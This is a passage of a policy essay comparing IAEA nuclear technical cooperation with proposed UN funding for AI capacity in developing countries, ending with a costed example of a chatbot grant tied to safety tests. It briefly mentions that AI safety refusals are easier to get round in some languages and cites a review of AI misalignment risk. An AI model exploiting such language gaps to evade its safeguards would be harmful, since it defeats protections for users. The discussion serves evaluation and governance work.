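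Miller's findings and those of Brown and Kaplow could both be right, because a power station brings inspectors and a dependence on foreign fuel, whereas a course in fuel chemistry gives a country useful skills with very little inspection or dependence. Suppliers learned to refuse the most dangerous items. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly succeeded in stopping planned exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in getting stricter safeguards on them. The buyers had justified all of these deals as part of an energy programme.

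### Yugoslavia

Hymans goes further than Miller and argues that civil nuclear cooperation can damage a weapons programme. His example is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received far more help than most countries. The Soviet Union built it a 6.5-megawatt research reactor and helped with a small training reactor. The United States offered a third reactor, along with $150,000 of equipment for a laboratory that could extract plutonium on an experimental scale. Norway taught Yugoslav scientists reprocessing, and in 1966 they extracted their first small amounts of plutonium. By 1981 Yugoslavia ranked seventh among all countries in total IAEA technical assistance received.

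In 1964 a US government estimate named Yugoslavia among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to. Tito ordered a weapons project in 1974. It ran until 1987 and failed.

Hymans mainly blames bad management for the programme's collapse, but says foreign help sped it up. Fellowships gave the best young scientists a way out of a poor police state, and many took it. During the 1950s, 440 scientists trained abroad. Most came home, some because they had failed to find a good job in the West, but several of the strongest stayed there. Those who returned with foreign contacts were also harder to control, because they could complain about the programme and had somewhere else to go. Scientists who wanted to publish had little reason to do secret weapons work.

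Emigration that leaves a poor country without radiation inspectors can therefore also leave it without bomb designers. But this protection is very unreliable. Hymans accepts that very large countries such as China and India have enough scientists to absorb the losses. He also mentions Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands, became a nuclear spy, and returned home, where he contributed greatly to the spread of nuclear weapons.

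Yugoslavia is also a poor example of aid leading to restraint. Tito had accepted help from both sides in the Cold War and had recently joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when he ordered the bomb project. The aid may still have weakened his ability to build a bomb.

### Was the aid conditional?

The IAEA did not give less aid to governments that refused to accept limits, which it would have needed to do to use aid as an incentive for restraint. GAO found that it did not require a country to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accept full safeguards to receive aid. The table shows who received technical cooperation anyway. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all of a country's nuclear material, and an additional protocol gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities.

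| Recipients | Period | Technical cooperation received |
|---|---|---|
| India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the treaty | 1997–2007 | $24.6 million |
| Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism | 1997–2007 | $55.7 million |
| 17 states and territories with no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force | 2007 | $6.7 million |
| 62 states and territories with no additional protocol in force | 2007 | $43.2 million |

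The last group received 46% of the programme's spending that year. IAEA officials told GAO that only the member states could change the rules, and the head of the Technical Cooperation Programme added that in the programme "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries".

Some of these figures are less worrying than they look. Most of the money for the three countries outside the treaty went to Pakistan, where projects included pest control and nuclear medicine. Of the 17 countries without comprehensive safeguards, 13 belonged to the treaty but were late, most by many years, with the safeguards agreement it required. They included Benin, Chad and Kenya, which probably had very little for inspectors to look at. Cutting off Kenya's $1.1 million would have hurt patients and farmers because the country was late with its agreement.

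The IAEA's assistance to Iran and Syria is harder to excuse. The Board of Governors found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, but the IAEA's projects there continued without restriction until February 2007. Even then the pressure came from the UN Security Council, which had banned help with sensitive nuclear work. The IAEA's Director General identified 22 projects that had to stop or could go ahead only case by case. In November 2008 the Board approved a study for a nuclear power plant in Syria while the IAEA was still investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor. The United States had called approval "wholly inappropriate", but let the project through after the IAEA promised to monitor it closely.

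Reactor exporters had become stricter by then. Since 1978 the United States has required its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the main group of supplier countries adopted the same rule in 1992. A country could therefore be ineligible to buy a reactor from these suppliers and still receive IAEA technical cooperation.

The IAEA could withhold a cobalt source from a country with no working regulator, but it had no equivalent rule for a country that kept inspectors away from its nuclear material.

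### Proposals with only a title

Without a general condition, the IAEA and its members have to judge each project separately. The United States set up its own reviews after GAO criticised the programme in 1997. Specialists at US national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals from 1998 to 2006, but saw only the title for 97% of them. IAEA staff discussed the details only with the country requesting the project.

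The specialists flagged 43 proposals as possible weapons risks or as needing more information, and the IAEA approved at least 34 of them. GAO could not find out whether the US State Department had raised the specialists' concerns, because the department could produce records for only one case.

This does not show that the IAEA approved 34 dangerous projects. A specialist who sees only the words "nuclear fuel" has good reason to ask for more information, and many of the answers may have been reassuring. The State Department said that no project in the four countries on its terrorism list had been shown to contribute to weapons of mass destruction. GAO replied that nobody could be sure with so little information. The IAEA's safeguards department began screening projects in 2004, but the agency would not tell GAO how many the department had flagged.

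The one documented case is Iran's 2006 request for help with a heavy water reactor near Arak. Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, but this type of reactor can also be a good source of plutonium for weapons. The IAEA's staff supported the proposal, which was called "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". But the United States and other members objected, and the Board did not approve it.

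The title may have been honest. Safety advice might have made the reactor safer, but it would also have helped Iran finish it. Safety assistance for a reactor that makes plutonium can add to weapons capability, whereas helping a hospital handle the cobalt in its radiotherapy machine more safely brings no one closer to a nuclear explosive. Reviewers therefore can't approve a reactor project just because it has "safety" in its name. The Board was already watching Iran closely in 2006, and it might well have approved a similar request from a less suspect government.

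### Board seats and concessions

The IAEA had no formal rule linking aid to restraint, but it may have had an informal one. Getmansky studied 157 member states from 2004 to 2012 and used their votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how much their policy preferences differed from those of the United States. Among governments that disagreed with the United States, those with a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors or an additional protocol in force were more likely to receive aid, and in some cases received more of it. Neither the seat nor the protocol had this effect for governments that shared American preferences.

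Getmansky argues that aid goes to governments that would not cooperate without it. Giving more help to countries that accept the additional protocol's tougher inspections is roughly the bargain that Atoms for Peace promised. The advantage of a Board seat is harder to defend, since holding one does not increase a country's need for help. Need did have some influence, as poorer countries were more likely to get help with health and farming, while fuel cycle projects went to relatively well-off members.

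Some of this may have a less political explanation. A government that joins the Board may send more diplomats to Vienna, learn how the programme works and submit more requests. The public records show which countries received aid, but not which ones asked and were refused.

The sums were also small, averaging about $400,000 a year in national projects per member state. No government that seriously wanted nuclear weapons would give them up for that. A government with nothing to hide might accept extra inspections in return, which is still useful because inspectors can then spend more time on other countries. The promise of a reactor is a much bigger incentive. Getmansky cites research by Ariel Levite finding that offers of civil nuclear cooperation from individual governments helped dissuade some countries from acquiring weapons.

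American officials have described the bargain in the opposite order. Ford (2018), in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech to an IAEA conference, argued that safeguards and export controls come first because they give suppliers the confidence to share. This describes the reactor trade fairly well but is less convincing for technical cooperation. Ford's own list of countries whose projects he credited to the nonproliferation system included Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

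These studies examine which countries received help and which sought weapons, but they do not estimate how many governments would have refused to sign the treaty without Article IV's promise of help. If the promise brought in even a few countries that would otherwise have stayed out to keep the option of building weapons, that benefit could easily outweigh the extra risk from some fuel cycle projects. The IAEA might have kept most of this benefit by offering generous help with medicine, farming and safety, and very little with the fuel cycle, but many of the governments whose signatures mattered might not have accepted that offer.

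## Proposals to fund AI capacity in developing countries

Artificial intelligence has no equivalent of the Technical Cooperation Programme, only proposals for one. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for $3 billion to start a global fund. As of early December the fund did not exist, and no one seems to have publicly pledged money to it.

Most of the proposals concern computing power, data and skills. It is less clear whether they would also pay for AI evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, tools and legal powers a country needs to test AI systems and act on the results. Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to answer patients' questions about medicines. With computing power and trained programmers, it can adapt an existing model and put it online. To find out whether the answers are dangerous, it needs test questions in its patients' languages and doctors to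 grade the answers. It also needs somebody outside the project with the power to switch the system off, and incident reporting so that a clinic that gets a dangerous answer can warn the others.

### Two years of proposals

The UN formed its AI Advisory Body, a group of experts, in October 2023. The group's September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a global fund. In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation adopted the same month, governments asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building", taking the group's recommendation into account. The request did not mention testing, regulators or incidents, and it did not commit anyone to pay. *Objective 5.9*, the UN's progress page for this request, marks the first milestone as completed, but that milestone only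 required Guterres to submit a report.

The UN report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, submitted in July 2025, contains the most detailed plan so far. The table compares this plan with the experts' proposals.

| | Advisory body, 2024 | Secretary-General, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $350 million to $1 billion a year, including help in kind | $1 billion to $3 billion to start |
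| Contributors | Public and private donors | Mainly governments and foundations, with development banks and companies |
| Governing body | An independent structure | A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including recipients' representatives |
| Computing power, data and skills | Yes | Yes |
| Testing AI systems | Tools, mainly for developers | No specific provision |
| Regulators | Training for officials through a linked network | Training |
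| Incident reporting | Not from the fund | No |

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion, the top of his range. He spoke of skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In the same speech, he announced that the UN had appointed a scientific panel of 40 AI experts (Guterres, *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

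The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all governments, met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share lessons, according to *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the UN transcript of its closing session. It therefore has no money to give to regulators or anyone else. But it did widen the discussion to include 111 countries that, according to Guterres, had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

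### Who would pay

Guterres wants the initial money to last two to four years, which works out at between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year. The experts' estimate falls within that range and, they noted, was less than 1% of what private companies invested in AI in 2023.

The fund would start with the countries that have the least AI capacity. Most are probably among the 92 UN members that are least developed, landlocked or small island states. If the fund gave all 92 an equal share, each would get about $11 million to $33 million. That could pay for a good deal of training and rented computing power, though not for a large data centre.

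Raising the money may be difficult. The UN experts looked at the Joint SDG Fund, an existing pool for development work that had distributed $223 million since 2017. The private sector had contributed $83,155 of the fund's income. The fund's policy stream for digital technology had paid for one project, worth $250,000, and had spent just over 2% of the money by the end of 2023, its first year.

Guterres suggests that big technology companies donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower. His report cites an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Unlike that charge, which passengers must pay, the donations would be voluntary, so a company could stop them at any time.

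Bonds might be more reliable. Under a scheme that pays for vaccines, governments sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges. The vaccine programme gets the money at once, and governments repay investors over time. Guterres mentions data centres as a possible use for AI bonds, but binding pledges would also suit a regulator, which has to pay salaries every year.

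Others have announced larger sums than the UN's. In 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. Guterres warns in his report that several such announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from.

### What the money could buy

The experts' estimate covered "talent, compute, training data, model development and interdisciplinary collaboration". Their recommendation also listed testing and benchmarking tools, which the advisory body intended to encourage safer model development. These tools could help a programmer check a new model, but a regulator would still need staff and legal powers from elsewhere.

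In a separate recommendation, the experts proposed that governments voluntarily tell each other about serious incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". This would cover a cyberattack that overwhelmed a country's emergency services, but probably not a medical chatbot that told a few patients to take the wrong dose. A third recommendation called for a register of "standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems". Neither the register nor the incident sharing came with a budget for the countries that would have to use them.

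By 2025, the testing tools were no longer included. Guterres's fund would pay for a minimum capacity in "skills, compute, data and models", a national AI strategy and international cooperation. His report expects this capacity to equip "legislators, regulators and officials with the knowledge required to develop effective laws". Such training is useful, but it does not fund inspectors' salaries or give anyone the right to examine a company's model.

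On a generous reading of the report, the fund could also pay for testing. The report says the minimum capacity should support "impactful and safe experimentation with AI", and a government could argue that safe experiments require testing. The fund would be demand-driven, so a country could include a testing team in its proposal. But a ministry that wants computing power has little reason to spend part of its grant on people who might delay its project.

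The fund could change that by tying payments to results, as Guterres recommends. A country might get its second payment only after testing its first AI system and publishing the findings. However, none of the report's example milestones, which are for a related debt relief scheme, requires testing. They are setting up computing infrastructure, training a given number of AI professionals and writing a national strategy.

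The order in which countries are supposed to develop is a bigger problem. Guterres divides them into five tiers, from 0 ("AI nascent") to 4 ("AI developers"). To reach tier 1, a country needs computing power, data, skills, the ability to reuse existing models, a strategy and a national AI centre. Some regulation emerges at that stage, but laws on discrimination, security and accountability come as a country moves from tier 2 to tier 3. The fund would concentrate on tiers 0 and 1. Yet countries in tier 1 are already trying out AI in health, education and agriculture, where mistakes can hurt people.

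### Testing in local languages

The new scientific panel published a brief on AI capacity in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build smaller ones for particular tasks, and do not need to build the most advanced models themselves. The panel thought data had the most value for reuse, although it attracted the least investment.

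The panel gave evaluation more weight than Guterres's 2025 report did. It found that AI systems perform much worse in many languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore answer it in a Caribbean creole. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the panel's work, lists "the capacity to evaluate and govern AI systems" among the things that determine whether a country benefits.

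The panel's remedy is to have native speakers help write test questions. This could add little cost where a project already pays speakers to collect text for adapting a model. The project would have to keep the test questions out of the training data, or the model could learn the answers and appear safer than it is. A fund that paid for language data could require a test set as part of the same grant.

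These tests would help a health ministry a great deal but would not cover every danger. Few countries have the experts to test whether an advanced model can break into a bank's computers, and small states would gain little by each running such tests separately.

### A framework within a year

Guterres spoke on 23 November 2026 at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called for a global framework for managing AI risks and urged governments to develop it within a year, as Al Jazeera and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The framework would include common approaches to testing, safety standards, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

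This proposal comes closer to funding evaluation than the earlier ones. The list of contents in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) ends with "support so that every country can put them into practice", but Guterres did not attach a sum to this support. He presented his fund as a way to narrow the gap between countries in managing AI risks, and said the summit could help every country test AI systems locally. The fund's published plan would have to change to support such testing.

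The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks and proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI models. The chips are easier to budget for than the institutions because a donor can count them.

The next day, Guterres told the UN Security Council that governments should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find the money and negotiate the framework. The second Global Dialogue, due in New York in 2027 according to eTrade for all, is an obvious place to discuss both.

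### Conditions for countries or for companies

Poor countries have good reason to fear safety conditions on AI funding. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, and a strategy is much easier to produce than a working regulator. A fund that required a regulator first would exclude most of the countries it was meant to help. The Group of 77, which rejects conditionality in nuclear aid, would probably reject it in AI funding too.

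Governments are concerned about speed, but they also want to decide for themselves what to build. In *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, praises the New Delhi summit for putting those countries' needs at the centre of the debate. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, civil society groups call for AI development led by the Global South and based on human rights.

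Leaders at Bridgetown proposed conditions for companies instead. An interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency. Mottley said it should be "a condition of the sale". President Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, to get access to markets. Conditions like these would not delay a grant. But a company would lose little by refusing to sell to Barbados, so small states would have to make such demands together.

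Mottley also said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the summit, 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). So rich donors are not the only ones who want regulation. A government can object to making safety a condition of access and still want someone to pay for its regulator.

Several researchers and donor governments favour that kind of help. In ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), think tanks advise the G7, a group of rich democracies, to share knowledge about enforcement and support countries with few resources. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* argues that AI has outpaced regulators in most of the world and proposes that foundations fund a temporary international body. Finland's transport ministry concluded from Bridgetown that AI should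 be well governed and its benefits shared more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

Donors could pay for safety separately so that it doesn't compete with computing power for the same grant. The World Bank does something similar with its Digital Development Partnership, which mainly supports broadband, digital services and data. Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands pay into an associated trust fund that helps countries build cybersecurity. A similar trust fund for AI could pay for testers and incident reporting while the main fund paid for chips and data.

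Other donors may prefer to run their own programmes so they can choose the country and start without waiting for a UN committee. Some of these programmes cover regulation. Germany's development agency, for example, trains officials to write purchasing rules for AI and assess its likely effects. Guterres reports that more than 87% of the agency's graduates put national AI strategies into practice within 18 months, but he gives no figure for how many have assessed an AI system.

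Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread in developing countries needed to speed up. Guterres's report invites companies to offer cheap services, including credits for computing power, in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers. These services could let a hospital or university start using AI long before a global fund pays out. But they are a poor way to pay for testing, because a ministry that depends on a company's free credits may be reluctant to publish bad results about that company's model.

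## Which parts would carry over to AI capacity funding

The IAEA has leverage over a hospital because the hospital cannot easily get a cobalt source elsewhere. A health ministry that wants AI can often subscribe to an online service the same day, or download a free model and run it on its own computers. A fund that copied the IAEA's condition would therefore have much less to withhold. But other parts of the nuclear arrangement, such as sharing experts among neighbouring countries, never depended on the technology being scarce.

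### The analogy and its critics

Most research that compares AI with nuclear technology is about weapons, arms races and catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four areas: the early history of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Some of the works propose sharing AI's benefits, but none of the four areas is about helping poorer countries build regulators.

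The proposals closest to Atoms for Peace combine access with control of chips. Under "Chips for Peace", a framework from the legal research institute LawAI, the United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international AI agency backed by a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

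Critics think the comparison fails because chips can't be controlled the way nuclear materials can. Afina and Lewis point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can measure, whereas AI is mostly software. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They expect China to catch up in chips and better algorithms to reduce the need for the best ones.

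*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series Hatz co-wrote, raises some of the same doubts. AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material, so a bargain that trades access for restraint has no clear line to enforce. A nuclear donor can pay for radiotherapy and refuse to help with the fuel cycle, where aid has been associated with weapons programmes. But a general AI model that summarises medical records may also help someone write malicious software.

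Hatz's review argues that the comparison can show what will not work, even where the technologies differ. That is a good reason to study the IAEA, though not to copy it. The critics' objections are much stronger against the weapons bargain than against help for regulators, because training inspectors does not require a monopoly. Kahn and Horowitz prefer to work through existing institutions, and Afina and Lewis suggest something like the US Food and Drug Administration. In a poor country, either approach would need staff who can read a test report and act on it.

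*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 safeguards tools one at a time for possible use on AI. The IAEA's ways of pairing aid with safety should also be assessed individually, because they depend on different things.

| Nuclear method | What made it work, as far as it did | Does AI have this? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on delivery | The IAEA could hold back a physical source | Only where an outsider pays for computing, a data centre or a public contract |
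| Staged readiness | A first reactor takes more than a decade and has clear decision points | Partly for data centres, hardly at all for software |
| Peer review | Experienced regulators compared their colleagues with a written standard | Few experienced reviewers, and no settled standard for testing |
| Standards in assistance agreements | One body set the limits and kept them up to date | The clause is easy to copy, but many of the limits do not exist |
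| Pooled regional staff | Neighbours could share a costly service that each needed occasionally | Yes, more so than in nuclear safety |
| Regulators trained by the seller's country | That country's regulator had already licensed the design | Rarely, because the developer usually knows the most |

### What a donor can still withhold

The IAEA ships a radioactive source once and can ask to see the hospital's licence first. An online AI service involves no shipment, and anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the most advanced models. A country that loses a grant for failing a safety condition may therefore lose only a year's progress or less, plus whatever computing power it needed to serve many people at once.

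Subsidised computing, data centre loans and public procurement do have a moment of delivery. The IAEA's leverage largely ends when a cobalt source clears customs, but a fund that rents computing for a project pays month by month and can stop. If the project collapses, it leaves no dangerous machine behind, although somebody could still run a copy of the model elsewhere. However, switching off a service that patients depend on could hurt them, as removing a radiotherapy machine would.

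A lender funding a data centre can hold back money before construction and again before the chips arrive. An inspector can then count the chips, which is worth doing because some may be smuggled. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. But counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. A safety condition on the building would miss most of what matters about its use, because a data centre may rent its machines to hundreds of customers whose systems need different tests. A hospital's chatbot, for example, needs different tests from a bank's fraud detector.

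Public procurement looks the most useful of the three. Whenever a contract ends, a ministry can insist on tests in the next one and refuse to pay for a system that fails them. It doesn't need an international fund for this, though it may need help writing the contract. The IAEA gives countries model regulations to adapt, and a fund could similarly offer model contract terms.

### Standards without settled tests

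Nobody has an instrument for measuring the most serious dangers of AI that is as good as a radiation detector. A detector measures the same thing in Goiânia and Vienna, and an inspector can compare its reading with a limit that governments have agreed on.

A review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how far the science of evaluating AI has to go. The AI company Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, to be low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but they were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. More access might have helped, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues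 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

If METR cannot rule out these dangers, a two-person testing unit in Malawi cannot either, so a fund should not require a government to certify that an advanced model is free of them.

A health ministry mostly needs easier tests, such as whether a chatbot recommended the right dose of a medicine, which a pharmacist can judge without a theory of misalignment. An assistance agreement could therefore begin with duties that do not depend on unsettled science: testing the system in its users' languages, publishing the results, naming an authority that can stop it, and reporting serious incidents.

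The IAEA's standard agreement requires governments to follow its safety standards, including later revisions. A similar clause in AI funding agreements would let the AI tests improve without a new negotiation. But recipients would have to take more on trust, because a few companies and rich governments might write the tests without the kind of consensus behind the nuclear standards. Before signing, a recipient would be wise to ask for a seat on the committee that writes the tests.

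Peer review could begin sooner, because much of it has little to do with the technology. Visiting regulators can check whether an AI authority has its own budget, whether it can enter a ministry's offices, and whether its head can refuse the minister. The reviewers who assessed radiation safety in Kenya asked similar questions. But visitors could not say with much confidence whether the authority's tests would catch a dangerous model. The reviewers who visited Japan in 2007 commented only mildly on severe accidents, even though they had a written standard to cite, and AI reviewers would have less to base their criticism on.

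Openness is a problem for both kinds of review. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping confidential information from other AI developers. But METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The IAEA's peer reviews could adopt the same practice. When a government doesn't publish a review, a short public note of what was withheld would at least help donors know where to ask.

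### Slow regulators and falling prices

The Milestones Approach suits reactors because they take so long to build that a government has years to hire a regulator. The institutions also developed slowly. Röhrlich notes that it took over a decade after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority, and the Model Project took about ten years to get some 60% of its countries through the first milestone.

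AI prices fall sharply in less time than that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

The cost of a given level of AI performance falls more slowly as that level gets older, by about 4.7-fold a year after two years. Even at that rate, it would drop nearly 500-fold in four years, the time Jamaica took to get from a radiation law to regulations. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. For example, the cost of having doctors check a chatbot's answers does not fall every quarter. Still, a system that only a national hospital can afford when parliament starts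 debating a law may be affordable for every village clinic when the law takes effect.

A fund could apply stages to each use of AI rather than put whole countries through numbered phases, which most users would already have skipped. A medicines chatbot might first answer questions from hospital staff, then from patients at one clinic, and then from the public, with a test before each step. Afina and Lewis recommend a gradual launch of this kind, with audits and risk assessments. The "if-then commitments" in the Atoms for Peace series apply a similar idea to developers, who could continue their work unless tests revealed one of the dangerous abilities agreed on in advance.

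Using existing regulators would also save years. The medicines regulator could oversee health chatbots and the central bank could oversee lending software, as Kahn and Horowitz's preference for existing institutions implies. This works less well in countries where the medicines regulator has only a few staff, which are the countries the fund is meant to serve first. Even so, they would make more progress by adding two testers to a weak regulator than by waiting for parliament to create a new one.

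### Sharing testers

Pooling safety work across countries carries over better than any other method from nuclear cooperation. If Kenya and Tanzania use the same AI model, a test of its Swahili answers is useful to both, and the testers need not visit either country. One regional team could test the models its members commonly use, in the region's main languages, and send them all the results. Pooling is harder in radiation safety, because an expert who checks the shielding of a treatment room in Ghana learns little about the shielding of one in Togo.

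National testing would still matter because ministries adapt models to their own needs, countries stock different medicines, and a model that passed in March may have changed by June. As with radiation, only a national authority could order a ministry to switch its system off.

A regional team could also pass on warnings. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) describes the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which spreads information quickly in a nuclear crisis, and suggests something similar for national emergencies involving AI. A smaller service might get more use. For example, if a chatbot in one country recommended a dangerous dose, a neighbouring country using the same model would want to know that day.

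Keeping AI testers may be harder than keeping radiation inspectors. An inspector who wants a European salary usually has to emigrate, but an AI tester may be able to work for a foreign company from home. A regional team could offer better pay and more colleagues than a small ministry, but it would take the best people from the national authorities it is supposed to help.

### When the developer is abroad

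Russian advisers could help Bangladesh judge its reactor because Russia's regulator had already licensed one like it. Few governments license AI models before release, so the seller's country may have no comparable review to share. Companies hold most of the knowledge. They built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). A ministry that asked for similar help with AI would probably get its training from the developer, which has a more direct conflict of interest than a foreign regulator.

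The developer might also withhold the information the ministry most needs. Hatz's review describes Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that more complex technologies required more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI companies have similar secrets to protect, as Anthropic's redactions show. Freely downloadable models are easier to assess because independent engineers can test them without the developer's permission. A country that chose such a model could hire an adviser from elsewhere, as Turkey did with its Czech institute.

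A bigger difference is where the risk arises. Once a cobalt source leaves the factory, its danger depends mainly on how the hospital shields, uses and disposes of it, all of which a local inspector can see. An AI model's behaviour depends heavily on how the developer trained it, and if the model runs as an online service, the developer can change it while people are using it. Even an excellent regulator in the recipient country might not learn of the change until the answers got worse.

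Conditions on the recipient therefore cover only part of the risk. A fund would also need terms with its suppliers, such as notice before a model changes, access for testers, and prompt reports of serious incidents to every country that uses the model. A fund buying for dozens of countries would be more likely to get these terms than Barbados alone. It could still do little about the catastrophic risks that METR examined. Reducing those risks requires oversight of the developers, mostly by the governments of the countries where they work.

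### A computing grant with a safety condition

Suppose a health ministry asks a fund for $2 million to turn an open model into a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines in two local languages. The ministry needs $400,000 to adapt the model and $1.6 million for two years of computing power, which the fund would pay in eight quarterly instalments of $200,000. The fund agrees on condition that the national medicines regulator tests the chatbot before each instalment, publishes the results, and can suspend the service. These figures are invented, but they show roughly where the money and time would go.

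The regulator writes 1,000 test questions in each language, and two clinicians grade each answer. Each question takes 15 minutes to write, and each clinician takes six minutes to grade an answer.

| Item | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 2,000 questions | 500 hours at $25 | $12,500 |
| First round of grading | 400 hours at $25 | $10,000 |
| Seven more rounds | 2,800 hours at $25 | $70,000 |
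| Two testers at the regulator | 2.5 years at $30,000 a year each | $150,000 |
| Total | | $242,500 |

The condition adds about 12% to the project's cost. The fund should pay this on top of the $2 million, so that the tests don't reduce the ministry's computing power, and send it directly to the regulator, so that the ministry doesn't control the testers' salaries. Those salaries are the largest part of the added cost, and somebody has to take over paying them when the grant ends.

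The launch could slip by only one to three months. Four people working ten hours a week would need about three months to write the questions, which they could do while programmers adapt the model. Ten clinicians working ten hours a week would then grade the answers in four weeks. If the chatbot failed, repairs and another round might take two more months. The drawback of waiting is that some patients will meanwhile ask a general chatbot that nobody has tested in their language.

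The delay could last years if the regulator had no legal power over software and the fund insisted on a new law. The health minister could instead sign an order allowing the regulator to suspend this one service. An order is weaker than a law because a later minister could cancel it, but the fund would notice and could stop the next instalment.

A pass would not prove that the chatbot was safe. If it gave dangerous answers to 0.3% of questions in one language, it would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in a test of 1,000 independent questions. At that rate, 50,000 patient questions a month in that language could produce about 150 dangerous answers. This estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble what patients ask. Clinics would need an easy way to report bad answers, and the regulator would need time to read the reports.

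The ministry could get round the condition by training the model on the test questions, so the regulator should keep them secret and replace some each quarter. The ministry could also submit one version for testing and run another, so the testers should sometimes pose as patients and question the live service.

The ministry's simplest way to avoid the tests would be to refuse the grant. A company might offer free computing with no conditions, much as a reactor seller's government may offer a loan without asking about the buyer's regulator. The ministry could also wait for prices to fall, then pay for the computing from its own budget and drop the tests. At the average rate Roodman and Bye found, the computing in each $200,000 instalment would cost about $15,000 after one year, or about $43,000 at the slower rate for older levels of performance.

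The fund would keep more influence if it also paid for things that do not get cheaper so quickly, such as doctors' time and recordings and texts in local languages, because a ministry that wants those has a reason to stay in the program. The condition would not apply to a private clinic that put its own untested chatbot online, just as the IAEA's agreements do not cover a gauge that a factory bought for itself, but by then the country would have two people who knew how to test the chatbot.
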